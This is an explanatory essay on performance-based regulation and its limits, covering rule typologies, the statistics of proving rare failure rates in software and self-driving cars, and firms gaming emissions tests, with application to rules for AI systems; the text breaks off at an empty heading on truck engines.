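# Performance-based regulation, its limits, and what they mean for rules on AI systems

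## What is performance-based regulation, and why do regulators favour it?

Under performance-based regulation, the government states the result a firm must reach and leaves the method to the firm. The usual example is a limit on emissions from a factory chimney, which the owner may meet by any lawful means. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law collection, which required a builder to make the walls of a house solid and the hull of a ship tight but left materials and technique to the builder.

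Modern governments regulate car exhausts, buildings, aircraft and nuclear plants partly in this way, and people who draft rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice between requiring a result and requiring a technique. The best-known critic of the approach is Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns that the approach can work badly and create new problems where governments cannot properly define, measure or monitor the result they want, though he does not ask them to give it up.

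### Four rules for one chimney

Suppose soot from a factory is making people in the next town ill. A legislature could respond with at least four kinds of rule.

A regulator could cap a factory's soot at, say, 40 tonnes a year under a performance-based rule, which lawyers often call a performance standard. A prescriptive rule, or design standard, could require the factory to fit a particular fabric filter, and the factory would comply by installing it, however much soot still came out of the chimney. A management-based rule could require the factory to find out where its soot comes from, write a plan for reducing it, follow the plan and keep records, without specifying either the equipment or the tonnage. Under liability for harm, the regulator would demand nothing in advance but make the factory pay for the illness its soot causes.

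Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Management-based rules govern how the firm plans, prescriptive rules govern what it then does, and performance-based rules govern its output. Liability applies only after harm has happened, though the prospect of it may change a firm's behaviour much earlier.

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science and engineering, arranged the same types in a grid in its 2018 report on safety rules for hazardous industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* describes the grid's two axes. One separates rules that require an action (means) from rules that require a result (ends). The other separates narrow ("micro") rules, which aim at one contributor to a problem, from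 broad ("macro") rules, which direct the firm's attention to the problem as a whole.

| | Means: the firm must take an action | Ends: the firm must reach or avoid a result |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow: one contributor to the problem** | Prescriptive rule: fit this filter | Performance-based rule: emit no more than 40 tonnes of soot |
| **Broad: the problem as a whole** | Management-based rule: study your pollution, write a plan, follow it | Liability or general duty: pay for the harm your soot causes |

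Taxes and tradable permits go in the same cell as the emissions limit, because a pollution tax is charged on a measured output and a permit scheme limits each factory to the number of permits it holds. Telling narrow rules from broad ones takes more judgement. The American fuel-economy rule sets an average for a carmaker's whole fleet, and the committee counts it as broad because the committee treats fuel economy as the goal. If the goal were to burn less oil, the same rule would be narrow, since people can drive an efficient car further.

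Some regulators use the term "performance-based" more loosely than the grid does. As the National Academies point out, they apply it to management-based rules, although a duty to write and follow a safety plan does not set any level of performance.

### Rules that are prescriptive in all but name

Few rules are purely prescriptive or purely performance-based. Coglianese and Nash, summarising a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies, describe the two types as ends of a spectrum, with regulators choosing a point between them according to how much discretion they want firms to have. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) report a saying at the US Federal Aviation Administration that "Be safe" is the purest performance standard.

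A performance standard needs three parts before an inspector can enforce it: the requirement, which is the quality the regulator wants; the criterion, which puts a number on it; and the test, which shows whether the firm has met that number. Montgomery and colleagues take this division from David Hemenway's 1980 analysis of such standards. For a factory's emissions, the three parts might be clean air over the town, a limit of 40 tonnes a year, and an instrument in the chimney. Strictly speaking, the firm only has to pass the test, and passing it does not guarantee clean air.

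Some rules combine both types. *Breach of Faith* (Breger and Sapper, 2024) describes a 1938 American regulation that required larger aircraft engines to have a dual ignition system with at least two spark plugs per cylinder. In 1941 the regulator kept that specification but also allowed manufacturers to use any other ignition system they could prove was as reliable in flight. That alternative survives today.

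Other rules set a performance target but in practice dictate how to meet it. In 1988 a US court remarked that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule requiring headlights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that infrared equipment might one day be cheaper, which is fair, but a carmaker in 1988 had no such option. A very strict limit can have the same effect. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* gives the example of 2007, when the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the nitrogen oxides it allowed from engines by nearly 90 per cent. The rule named no device, but only catalytic converters could meet the new limit at the time, so most engine makers had to adopt them, as they would have under a rule that named them.

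The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal rules, has objected that it is misleading to call a rule a performance standard when there is "only one feasible way to meet it", as Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese quote in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. Even so, if somebody later invents another way to meet the limit, firms can use it at once, whereas a rule that names the device would need an amendment or a waiver.

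### Six ways in which performance-based rules differ

Even where firms have a real choice of method, performance-based rules vary a great deal. In a 2017 article, Coglianese lists six ways they differ, the most obvious being how specific the required result is. Coglianese and Nash compare two rules for controlling plants beside a railway track. A loose rule requires that vegetation not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", while a tight one requires it to stay at least three feet from the track. The loose rule is closer to what people care about, but the tight rule is easier to check because it doesn't leave the railway and the inspector to argue over what counts as a hazard.

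How close a rule's required result is to the regulator's goal is separate from how exact the rule is. A limit on the mercury a power station releases is close to the goal of preventing illness, because the path from mercury in the environment to illness is well understood. A British rule that an offshore platform must carry lifeboat places for 150 per cent of its workers is just as exact but much further from its ultimate goal of preventing deaths at sea. The further the required result is from the goal, the more the rule depends on the regulator's theory of how one leads to the other.

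Rules also differ in how the regulator determines performance. An instrument in a chimney can measure emissions directly and continuously. Nobody can measure the frequency of meltdowns at a particular nuclear plant in the same way, so the operator has to predict it with a computer model, and the rule's effectiveness depends on the model's accuracy. Regulators who distrust the predictions may dictate how firms build the models, which brings back much of the rigidity that the rule was meant to remove.

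A regulator may set the required level by deciding how much risk people should bear and working back to a number, or by looking at what existing equipment can achieve. A limit of 40 tonnes could come from either method, so readers cannot tell from the number alone whether the limit is safe or only achievable with existing equipment.

Coglianese's fifth dimension is who has to comply. In the 2017 article, Coglianese describes this by the characteristics of the regulated firms, such as their size or age. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019), a talk on the National Academies report, Coglianese describes it by the unit of analysis, individual or aggregate. For example, a limit may apply to each chimney or to the whole factory. If it applies to the whole factory, the owner can let one chimney emit more as long as another emits less.

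The last dimension is the burden of proof. A factory with patchy records is fairly safe if the regulator must prove a breach, but is in violation if it must prove its own compliance. Two rules with identical numerical limits can therefore impose very different requirements, and Coglianese concludes that policy-makers cannot assume all performance-based rules will work alike.

### The case for leaving the method to the firm

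The economic argument for performance-based regulation is that firms know more about their own operations than regulators do. A factory's managers know its fuel, machinery and prices, while inspectors see it only occasionally and from outside. A prescriptive rule requires the regulator to find the best method for every firm, whereas a performance-based rule requires it to choose only the level of performance and lets each firm look for its own cheapest way to reach it.

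Performance-based regulation can achieve the same result for less money. Suppose plants A and B each emit 100 tonnes of soot a year, and the government wants each to emit only 40. A prescriptive rule requiring both to install a filter would cost each plant $6 million a year, or $12 million in total, and remove 120 tonnes. If the government instead sets a limit of 40 tonnes per plant, Plant A, which is old and has no better option, still buys the filter for $6 million. Plant B can meet the limit by switching to a cleaner fuel for $2 million. The total reduction is the same, but it costs $8 million, and the government doesn't need to know about B's fuel supply.

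The result is general. Let *d* be the mandated device and *M* the set of all methods that meet the limit. Since the device meets the limit, *d* belongs to *M*, and the cheapest method in *M* cannot cost more than *d*. For every firm, then,

min *c*(*m*) ≤ *c*(*d*), taken over all *m* in *M*,

where *c* is that firm's cost. Firms for which the device was the best choice anyway lose nothing, and the rest gain.

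The inequality assumes that firms already know their options. Breger and Sapper, who are more sceptical, imagine an employer who must keep the noise reaching workers' ears to 90 decibels, does not know how, and has to hire a consultant. A rule requiring fibreglass panels 50 millimetres thick around the machines would have avoided that expense. In the example above, the limit costs less than the filter rule as long as plant B spends less than $4 million a year finding its better method. A large company with its own engineers will usually manage that, but a small one may not, so some small firms would rather have a regulator tell them exactly what to do.

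A uniform limit also costs more than necessary, as Bennear and Coglianese explain, because it requires the same level from plants with very different costs. Suppose that A could fit a smaller filter that removes 40 tonnes for $4 million, and that B could go further with its fuel and remove 80 tonnes for $3 million. The total is still 120 tonnes, but the cost falls from $8 million to $7 million. Tradable permits would lead to this split without any official working it out. Each plant receives 40 one-tonne permits, B sells 20 of them to A for, say, $75,000 each, and each plant saves $500,000 compared with the uniform limit. The trade is harmless only if a tonne of soot does equal damage wherever it falls. If A stands beside a school, the 20 extra tonnes it emits do more damage than the 20 extra tonnes B removes would have done.

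In the long run, the strongest argument for performance-based regulation is probably that it leaves room for innovation. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1982 that a design standard tends to freeze existing technology and favour the firms that already own it. Under the filter rule, an engineer who invents a cleaner burner would struggle to sell it, because every buyer would still have to install the filter. American shellfish regulations from the 1930s, cited by Breger and Sapper, support Breyer's point. They required separate picking and packing buildings to be no more than 100 yards apart, whereas the modern version requires enough space to keep the work sanitary. Breger and Sapper also note that established manufacturers have sometimes lobbied for prescriptive rules to keep newcomers out. Montgomery and colleagues treat fairness as a separate argument for performance-based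 rules, since a mandated device guarantees its seller a market.

Another argument for performance-based rules, which has little to do with cost, is that they force officials to state the result they want. Some participants in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarised thought that prescriptive rules could serve as a "fig leaf" for ignorance, because an agency can require a device for years without finding out how much safety it provides. Breyer thought that writing the required performance into a rule might be just as easy as mandating a machine, since an agency has to compare how different machines perform before it can sensibly mandate one. He also expected agencies to resist performance standards, because an inspector can see at a glance whether a filter is there.

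### Official support, and what it rested on

American governments have accepted this case for more than forty years. Montgomery and colleagues date the consensus among federal agencies to 1980 or earlier. In 1993 President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 required agencies, to the extent feasible, to specify performance objectives rather than how regulated parties must behave or comply. In its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, OMB called performance standards generally superior to design standards, and President Obama repeated Clinton's instruction in 2011. The clause remains in the order as amended in 2025 (Regulation Writers, *EO12866 amended by EO14215*).

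Evidence played a small part in regulators' preference for performance-based rules. Several people at the workshop believed these rules were probably better in the vast majority of situations, but conceded that they had little evidence for this. Coglianese and Nash then asked the participants, searched the academic literature and appealed to an international mailing list on regulatory policy, but found no systematic study that compared performance-based rules with the alternatives. Bennear and Coglianese, writing later, knew of research in favour of taxes and tradable permits, but of none that compared a uniform limit with a prescriptive rule for the same problem. In 2017, Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of the approach "largely theoretical, even conjectural" in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*.

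Nobody had shown that prescriptive rules do better either. But the missing evidence concerns something the economic argument assumes, which is that firms achieve the required result. In the example of the two plants, both rules are assumed to remove 120 tonnes of soot. The inequality proves that a limit is the cheaper way to achieve a given result, but not that real firms under a real limit will achieve it. That depends on measurement, incentives and enforcement.

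### How developers build and test AI models

Applying performance-based regulation to AI requires some knowledge of how AI models are built. An AI model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Programmers write a training procedure that sets these numbers, rather than writing them directly. The procedure repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how far its output falls short of a target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to narrow the gap. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next fragment of text from large amounts of data. Its developer then trains it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

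A boiler inspector can measure the thickness of a plate, but a trained model contains no line of code that makes it treat loan applicants fairly or refuse to help a poisoner. Researchers can so far interpret only part of what goes on inside it. Developers therefore judge a model mainly by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, used to compare models. The score is evidence of how well a model performs those tasks, and its performance on other tasks has to be inferred.

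That inference is easier when a model has one use. A hospital can check how well a model reads mammograms by testing it on scans from patients whose diagnoses are already known. People can use a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, for many purposes its developer did not choose. The same model may draft a contract for one person and answer a medical question for the next, so it has no single use to test. Anyone writing a performance-based rule for it must first decide which results, in which uses, the rule should specify.

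## Can the regulator measure the result it wants?

A regulator can measure the soot from a chimney, but not how many meltdowns a reactor will have or how many deaths a fault in flight software will cause. Regulators trying to measure results like these face three difficulties. The result may be so rare that nobody can observe enough cases to tell a safe firm from a dangerous one. The regulator may therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result, but the proxy may be too loosely related to what the regulator wants. A product may also behave differently under test than in use.

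Whether more testing helps a regulator depends on why the result is hard to measure. It helps when the result is moderately rare, but not when a proxy tracks the wrong thing or when the tests leave out conditions found in real use, such as rain on a test track.

### Proxies for safe reactors and safe meat

The political scientist Peter May studied two industries in which regulators had to choose a proxy for the result they wanted. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to move from prescriptive rules towards measured performance. Serious reactor accidents are far too rare to serve as the measure, so the NRC chose indicators it could track during a plant's ordinary operation, such as the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns, the unavailability of safety systems and releases of effluent.

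All of these are only loosely connected to safety. A plant may have few emergency shutdowns because its staff run it well or because they are reluctant to shut it down, and a regulator cannot tell which from the count alone.

The NRC also cared about safety culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that lead staff to report a problem or ignore it. Its chairman, Richard Meserve, argued that the agency did not need to assess culture separately, because a bad one would in time push an indicator past its threshold or show up in a routine inspection. That is reasonable if the indicators change before an accident happens. Inspectors were still spending about 5,000 hours a year on routine inspections at a typical site with two reactors, and 60 per cent of the NRC staff who answered questions about the new oversight process thought it would reduce safety margins. Their opinion doesn't prove that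 it did, and they may have had doubts because their own jobs were changing. May considers security and emergency planning extremely hard to gauge. If nobody has attacked a plant, for example, there is little evidence of how well its guards would defend it.

Meat inspection used a proxy based on the available science rather than on the original harm. In 1993 an outbreak of *E. coli* at Jack in the Box restaurants in Washington state killed four children and made about 400 other people ill. From 1997 the federal government required meat and poultry plants to identify, monitor and control the points where contamination could enter. This was mainly a management-based rule, but the government added bacterial tests to check whether these controls worked.

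Government inspectors tested samples for *Salmonella* and compared the results with an enforceable standard. Plants did their own testing for *E. coli*, and the government's criteria for those tests were not enforceable because researchers had not yet produced the data to support a standard. Inspectors therefore focused more on whether a plant was testing for *E. coli* than on the results. The only enforceable standard was for a different bacterium from the one that had killed the children. It was still useful because *Salmonella* also makes people ill, but litigants challenged both the reliability of the testing and how well a result indicated a threat to health.

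Critics of the system point to a ConAgra beef plant that had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak. May describes this as a failure by inspectors to act, so it is an example of weak enforcement at least as much as of a weak measure.

### Tests that differ from use

Fire safety shows how a building's results in a test can differ from its results in use. Under a performance-based fire code, an engineer may show that a building is safe by modelling how fire would spread through it, instead of following a prescribed list of doors and sprinklers. The code of the National Fire Protection Association, an American non-profit, specifies eight fire scenarios for the engineer to evaluate, but a building that performs well in all eight can still perform badly in a fire they don't cover. Vincent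 Brannigan, a fire-protection academic whose work May discusses, also objects that fire models are uncertain and that the number of deaths depends heavily on what people do in a fire, which may be largely unpredictable.

Adding test scenarios helps, but only with fires that somebody has thought of. The gap between test and real conditions is worse when a firm deliberately exploits it, as carmakers did in the diesel emissions tests. It is especially wide for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list their uses in advance.

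Officials may also be unwilling to state the result they want. In a survey of American officials who helped write building codes, only 20 per cent were comfortable giving a number for acceptable loss of life. Without such a number, nobody can calculate how much testing would be enough.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a product fails with an unknown probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that the trials are independent, so that one outcome tells us nothing about the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability at 5 per cent:

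(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

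To show that a product fails no more than once in a thousand uses, a firm needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A laboratory can run that many on a door latch or a smoke alarm. To show a failure rate of no more than one in a billion, the firm needs about 3 billion trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of operation, a single machine would have to run for about 342,000 years.

These figures apply only if no trial fails. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm that needed 3,000 trials now needs about 4,700. The test can also reject good products. A product that fails once in 2,000 uses is twice as safe as a limit of one in a thousand requires, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A product would have to be about ten times safer than the limit to pass three times out of four.

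The formula also assumes that the test resembles real use and that nobody changes the product afterwards. A thousand drives along the same empty road provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

### One failure in a billion

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, studied whether the reliability of software that lives depend on, such as flight controls, could be quantified. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a target failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission lasting one to ten hours.

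Software can have a failure rate even though code does not wear out. A program is either right or wrong for any given input, but the inputs it will receive are unpredictable. If it has a hidden fault, it fails whenever an input triggers that fault, so its failures look random from outside.

If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years, and the makers of such expensive systems can rarely afford to test more than ten.

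Engineers had hoped to avoid this by extrapolation. A team fixes each bug it finds, records the new failure rate after each fix, and then projects the trend forward. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. By then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

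Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently.

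Those programs were fairly unreliable, and very reliable ones might fail more independently, but nobody can find out by experiment. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that an experiment of practical length can disprove a model that assumes independence but cannot confirm it at the level of reliability that matters.

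The paper acknowledges that its argument applies to software that controls something continuously in real time, not to every program. A system that receives one input a day, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. A digital flight control system takes in ten or more inputs every second, so testers cannot compress its working life in this way.

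### How aviation regulators approve software they cannot test enough

Butler and Finelli leave engineers with two unappealing choices, to accept a much lower standard of reliability or to give up on proving reliability by experiment. Aviation has largely done the second. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, grades each program by how serious its failure would be and requires more evidence at higher grades. Developers must write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code and to a test, and have other people review the work. At the highest grade, their tests must exercise every condition in the code's decisions. DO-178C is mostly a management-based rule, with some prescriptive elements. A firm must show how it built and checked the software, but it doesn't have to measure how often the software fails.

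The approach gives an inspector something to check, but no feasible experiment can show that a particular development process yields software that fails only once in a billion hours. Years of service slowly provide some evidence afterwards. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would need 60 years without a failure to support the claim.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014), from the UK's defence research laboratory, offers a partial reply in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. But Ashmore accepts that this won't always be practical, and that standards are therefore unlikely to make it an explicit objective. A firm that only follows the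 standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk where measurement was possible. That seems a good reason for a regulator to ask for a reliability figure wherever a firm can produce one, and to rely on process where it can't.

### How many miles would a self-driving car need?

Self-driving cars are an easier case, because human drivers are much less reliable than flight software is supposed to be. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, a much higher rate than one in a billion.

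*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is the best-known calculation of how much test driving it would take to show that a fleet beats this rate. It calculates how many miles the fleet would need to drive to support each of three kinds of claim at 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim about the fleet | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
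|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, given a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row is the rule of three at work, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. The bottom row also requires the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For that, the formula is

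*n* = *r* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *r*))²,

where *h* is the human rate and *r* is the fleet's. The two numbers in the bracket come from the 95 per cent confidence and the 80 per cent chance of detection. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are very expensive to prove. If the fleet were 5 per cent safer than human drivers instead of 20 per cent, it would need 215 billion miles.

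When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would have needed about 500 years to reach 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety, at least for deaths and injuries, before the cars went on sale. They recommended simulation, pilot schemes and regulations that officials would revise as evidence came in, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

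Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagreed, and calculated that millions of miles are typically enough to validate a fleet against a strict standard for fatal crashes. Sweden was an exception at 1.9 billion miles, because its drivers have so few fatal crashes. In any comparison with human drivers, the safer the local drivers are, the more miles it takes to validate a fleet. The disagreement with RAND is smaller than it sounds, because RAND's figure for a clean record is also in the millions, at 275 million miles. Its figures in the billions are for estimating a crash rate precisely or proving a modest improvement.

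### What 271 million miles can settle

Driverless cars have now covered part of the mileage that looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

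By this comparison, the cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. They had about three crashes of this last kind, where human drivers would have had about 58. Although three is a small number, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Even a fleet with a true average of nine such crashes, about 85 per cent below the human figure, would record three or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time.

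These cars have not yet driven enough miles to confirm directly that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles. That distance is just short of the 275 million miles that RAND required, and RAND's figure assumed no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. The company's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it does not provide a separate death rate. It is still reasonable to expect fewer deaths, since the evidence that these cars cause fewer serious injuries is strong and the same kinds of crash produce both.

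An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with some 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places and years. Per mile, the driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

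The results vary by city. IIHS found a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and a rate 4 per cent above the human one in Austin, where the sample was small. For crashes with injuries, the company's own figures show a reduction of 90 per cent in San Francisco and 84 per cent in Austin. The two sets of figures cover different outcomes and mileages, so they needn't conflict. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. Even so, a regulator that licensed the cars city by city would judge them quite differently in San Francisco depending on which outcome its rule named.

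### Comparison groups, software updates and the company's own data

Crashes involving driverless cars and human drivers are reported differently, so analysts have to choose how to make the figures comparable. An American operator of driverless cars must report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, whereas most records of human crashes begin with a police report. The IIHS researchers read the account of each driverless-car incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo instead adjusts the human figures for injury crashes upwards, based on a federal estimate that about 32 per cent of such crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its 82 per cent reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

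A mismatch of units can cause a larger error. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out motorways. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the available mileage data are annual averages, and none of its cities has much snow. The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is probably the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, because the cars would replace those drivers. It is less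 useful for judging whether the cars drive as well as a sober taxi driver, and Waymo knows of no public data that would allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across the same range of outcomes.

More miles cannot make up for software updates, because the rule of three applies only when the product stays the same, and the 271 million miles cover many versions of the software. Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles before another replaces it. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, so a regulator could soon tell if the new version was much worse. But they would have only about two serious crashes and 0.1 deaths, so even a perfect record would not show with 95 per cent confidence that the new version was safer on either measure.

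The company judges each new version before release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It does not treat its crash record as proof that a new version is safe, so the decision to release has to rest on the safety case. Over the long run, it uses crash data to check whether this way of judging releases works. Aviation takes a similar approach.

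Measuring safety also depends on data that the companies hold. A legal order requires them to send crash reports to the federal road safety agency, which can investigate gaps in the reports. Waymo publishes the files behind its figures, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, which makes it much more open than most regulated firms. But it publishes the files voluntarily, and even the insurers' study relied on driverless mileage from the company. Every crash rate is calculated by dividing by mileage, so an error there would affect all the results. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports IIHS's argument that America's patchwork of data on autonomous vehicles makes accurate comparison difficult. A performance-based rule for these cars would first need to require every operator to report its mileage in a standard form.

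### How the law states the result

Section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a government minister to set out safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim to make approved vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (quoted in Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026).

This result is very close to what the public cares about, but it is defined very loosely. The section contains no death rate, mileage or level of confidence, so the precision has to come from the principles and the tests under them.

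The wording also sets a higher standard than the average driver's. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes in the United States. If those crashes disappeared and total mileage hardly changed, the American death rate would fall from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. The distance automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they match that rate would grow from 275 million miles to about 470 million. This is only a rough illustration, since some drunk drivers might have crashed sober. A proper calculation would require the number of miles careful drivers cover, which nobody records, so Parliament's standard is sensible but cannot currently be measured directly from crash statistics.

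UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, is more exact. It requires that an active system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable when another car cuts in, it uses a mathematical model of a competent driver, with a set reaction time and braking force. An engineer can test a system against that model on a track or in simulation, without waiting for fatal crashes. Fire engineers face the same limit, though, because passing shows how the system handles the modelled situations but not how it handles others.

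### Is human performance the right yardstick?

Human performance is an attractive standard for machines because officials don't have to name an acceptable number of deaths and the public already tolerates the risk. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of American state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers. The Streetsblog headline, by contrast, calls the human bar far too low. Both views can be right, since the average driver may be a fair standard for allowing autonomous vehicles on the road but too low a standard for how safe they should eventually become.

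The standard set by human drivers also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles driven in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars protected people better in crashes. A rule that requires a machine to match human drivers must therefore specify which drivers, cars and year to use for the comparison.

Driving is unusually well measured. Police forces have counted crashes for decades and governments estimate how far people drive, so there is already a human crash rate to compare self-driving cars against. Reed and colleagues observe that most human activities have no generally agreed measures of performance. Reading medical scans is one of the exceptions. Elsewhere, professionals judge one another. Doctors assess doctors, academics assess academics, and courts hear evidence from a person's peers when deciding whether that person took reasonable care.

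They propose using the same method for AI, by asking whether a system did at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. They suggest that regulators could raise the standard as better measures appear, and that society might sometimes accept a lower one. A diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist could still be worth having where specialists are scarce and waits are long.

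Expert review seems workable for judging a single decision after something has gone wrong. It is less suited to approving a system in advance. A panel of doctors can say whether one piece of advice was competent, but a regulator deciding whether to license a medical chatbot needs to know how often it gives bad advice, and how often doctors do. If bad advice is rare, the panel would have to read thousands of the chatbot's answers to estimate the rate, and somebody would have to collect thousands of comparable answers from doctors. Regulators of self-driving cars didn't have to collect comparable data on human drivers, because crash statistics already existed.

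## How can a firm pass the test without delivering the result?

Even when a regulator has a good test, firms can design their products to pass it. For example, an inspector might read the instrument in a factory's chimney every Tuesday. An owner who alters the readings commits fraud. One who burns clean fuel on Tuesdays and dirty fuel the rest of the week is teaching to the test, which is lawful if the rule mentions only the Tuesday reading. Both are forms of gaming. An owner who washes the soot out of the smoke and into the river really meets the limit, but pollutes the river. Coglianese calls that problem tunnel vision, because whoever wrote the rule considered only the air.

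Hino, a Japanese truck maker, allegedly committed plain fraud. In a consent decree published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026), the government accuses the company of regularly altering emissions test data for over a decade. The case covers about 105,000 highway engines.

A firm can teach to the test without lying. Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, sees nothing intrinsically wrong with a firm meeting a standard as cheaply as it can, and the economic case for performance-based rules relies on firms doing so. This becomes a problem when the cheapest way to pass does little to achieve the rule's purpose, as when American refiners met a petrol rule by removing the compounds that were cheapest to remove.

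Coglianese concedes that fraud, gaming and tunnel vision can arise under any kind of rule. A factory can install a mandated filter and then switch it off, and the official who mandated it may also overlook the river. But he thinks performance standards may make these failures more likely, because they focus firms on a narrowly specified goal. In *The Law of the Test*, Coglianese and Nash (2017) add that a firm free to find cheaper ways of cutting pollution can also look for cheaper ways of passing the test. The argument is plausible, but it rests on cases rather than a count of failures under each type of rule. The most detailed cases involve diesel engines.

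### Truck engines that changed after the test

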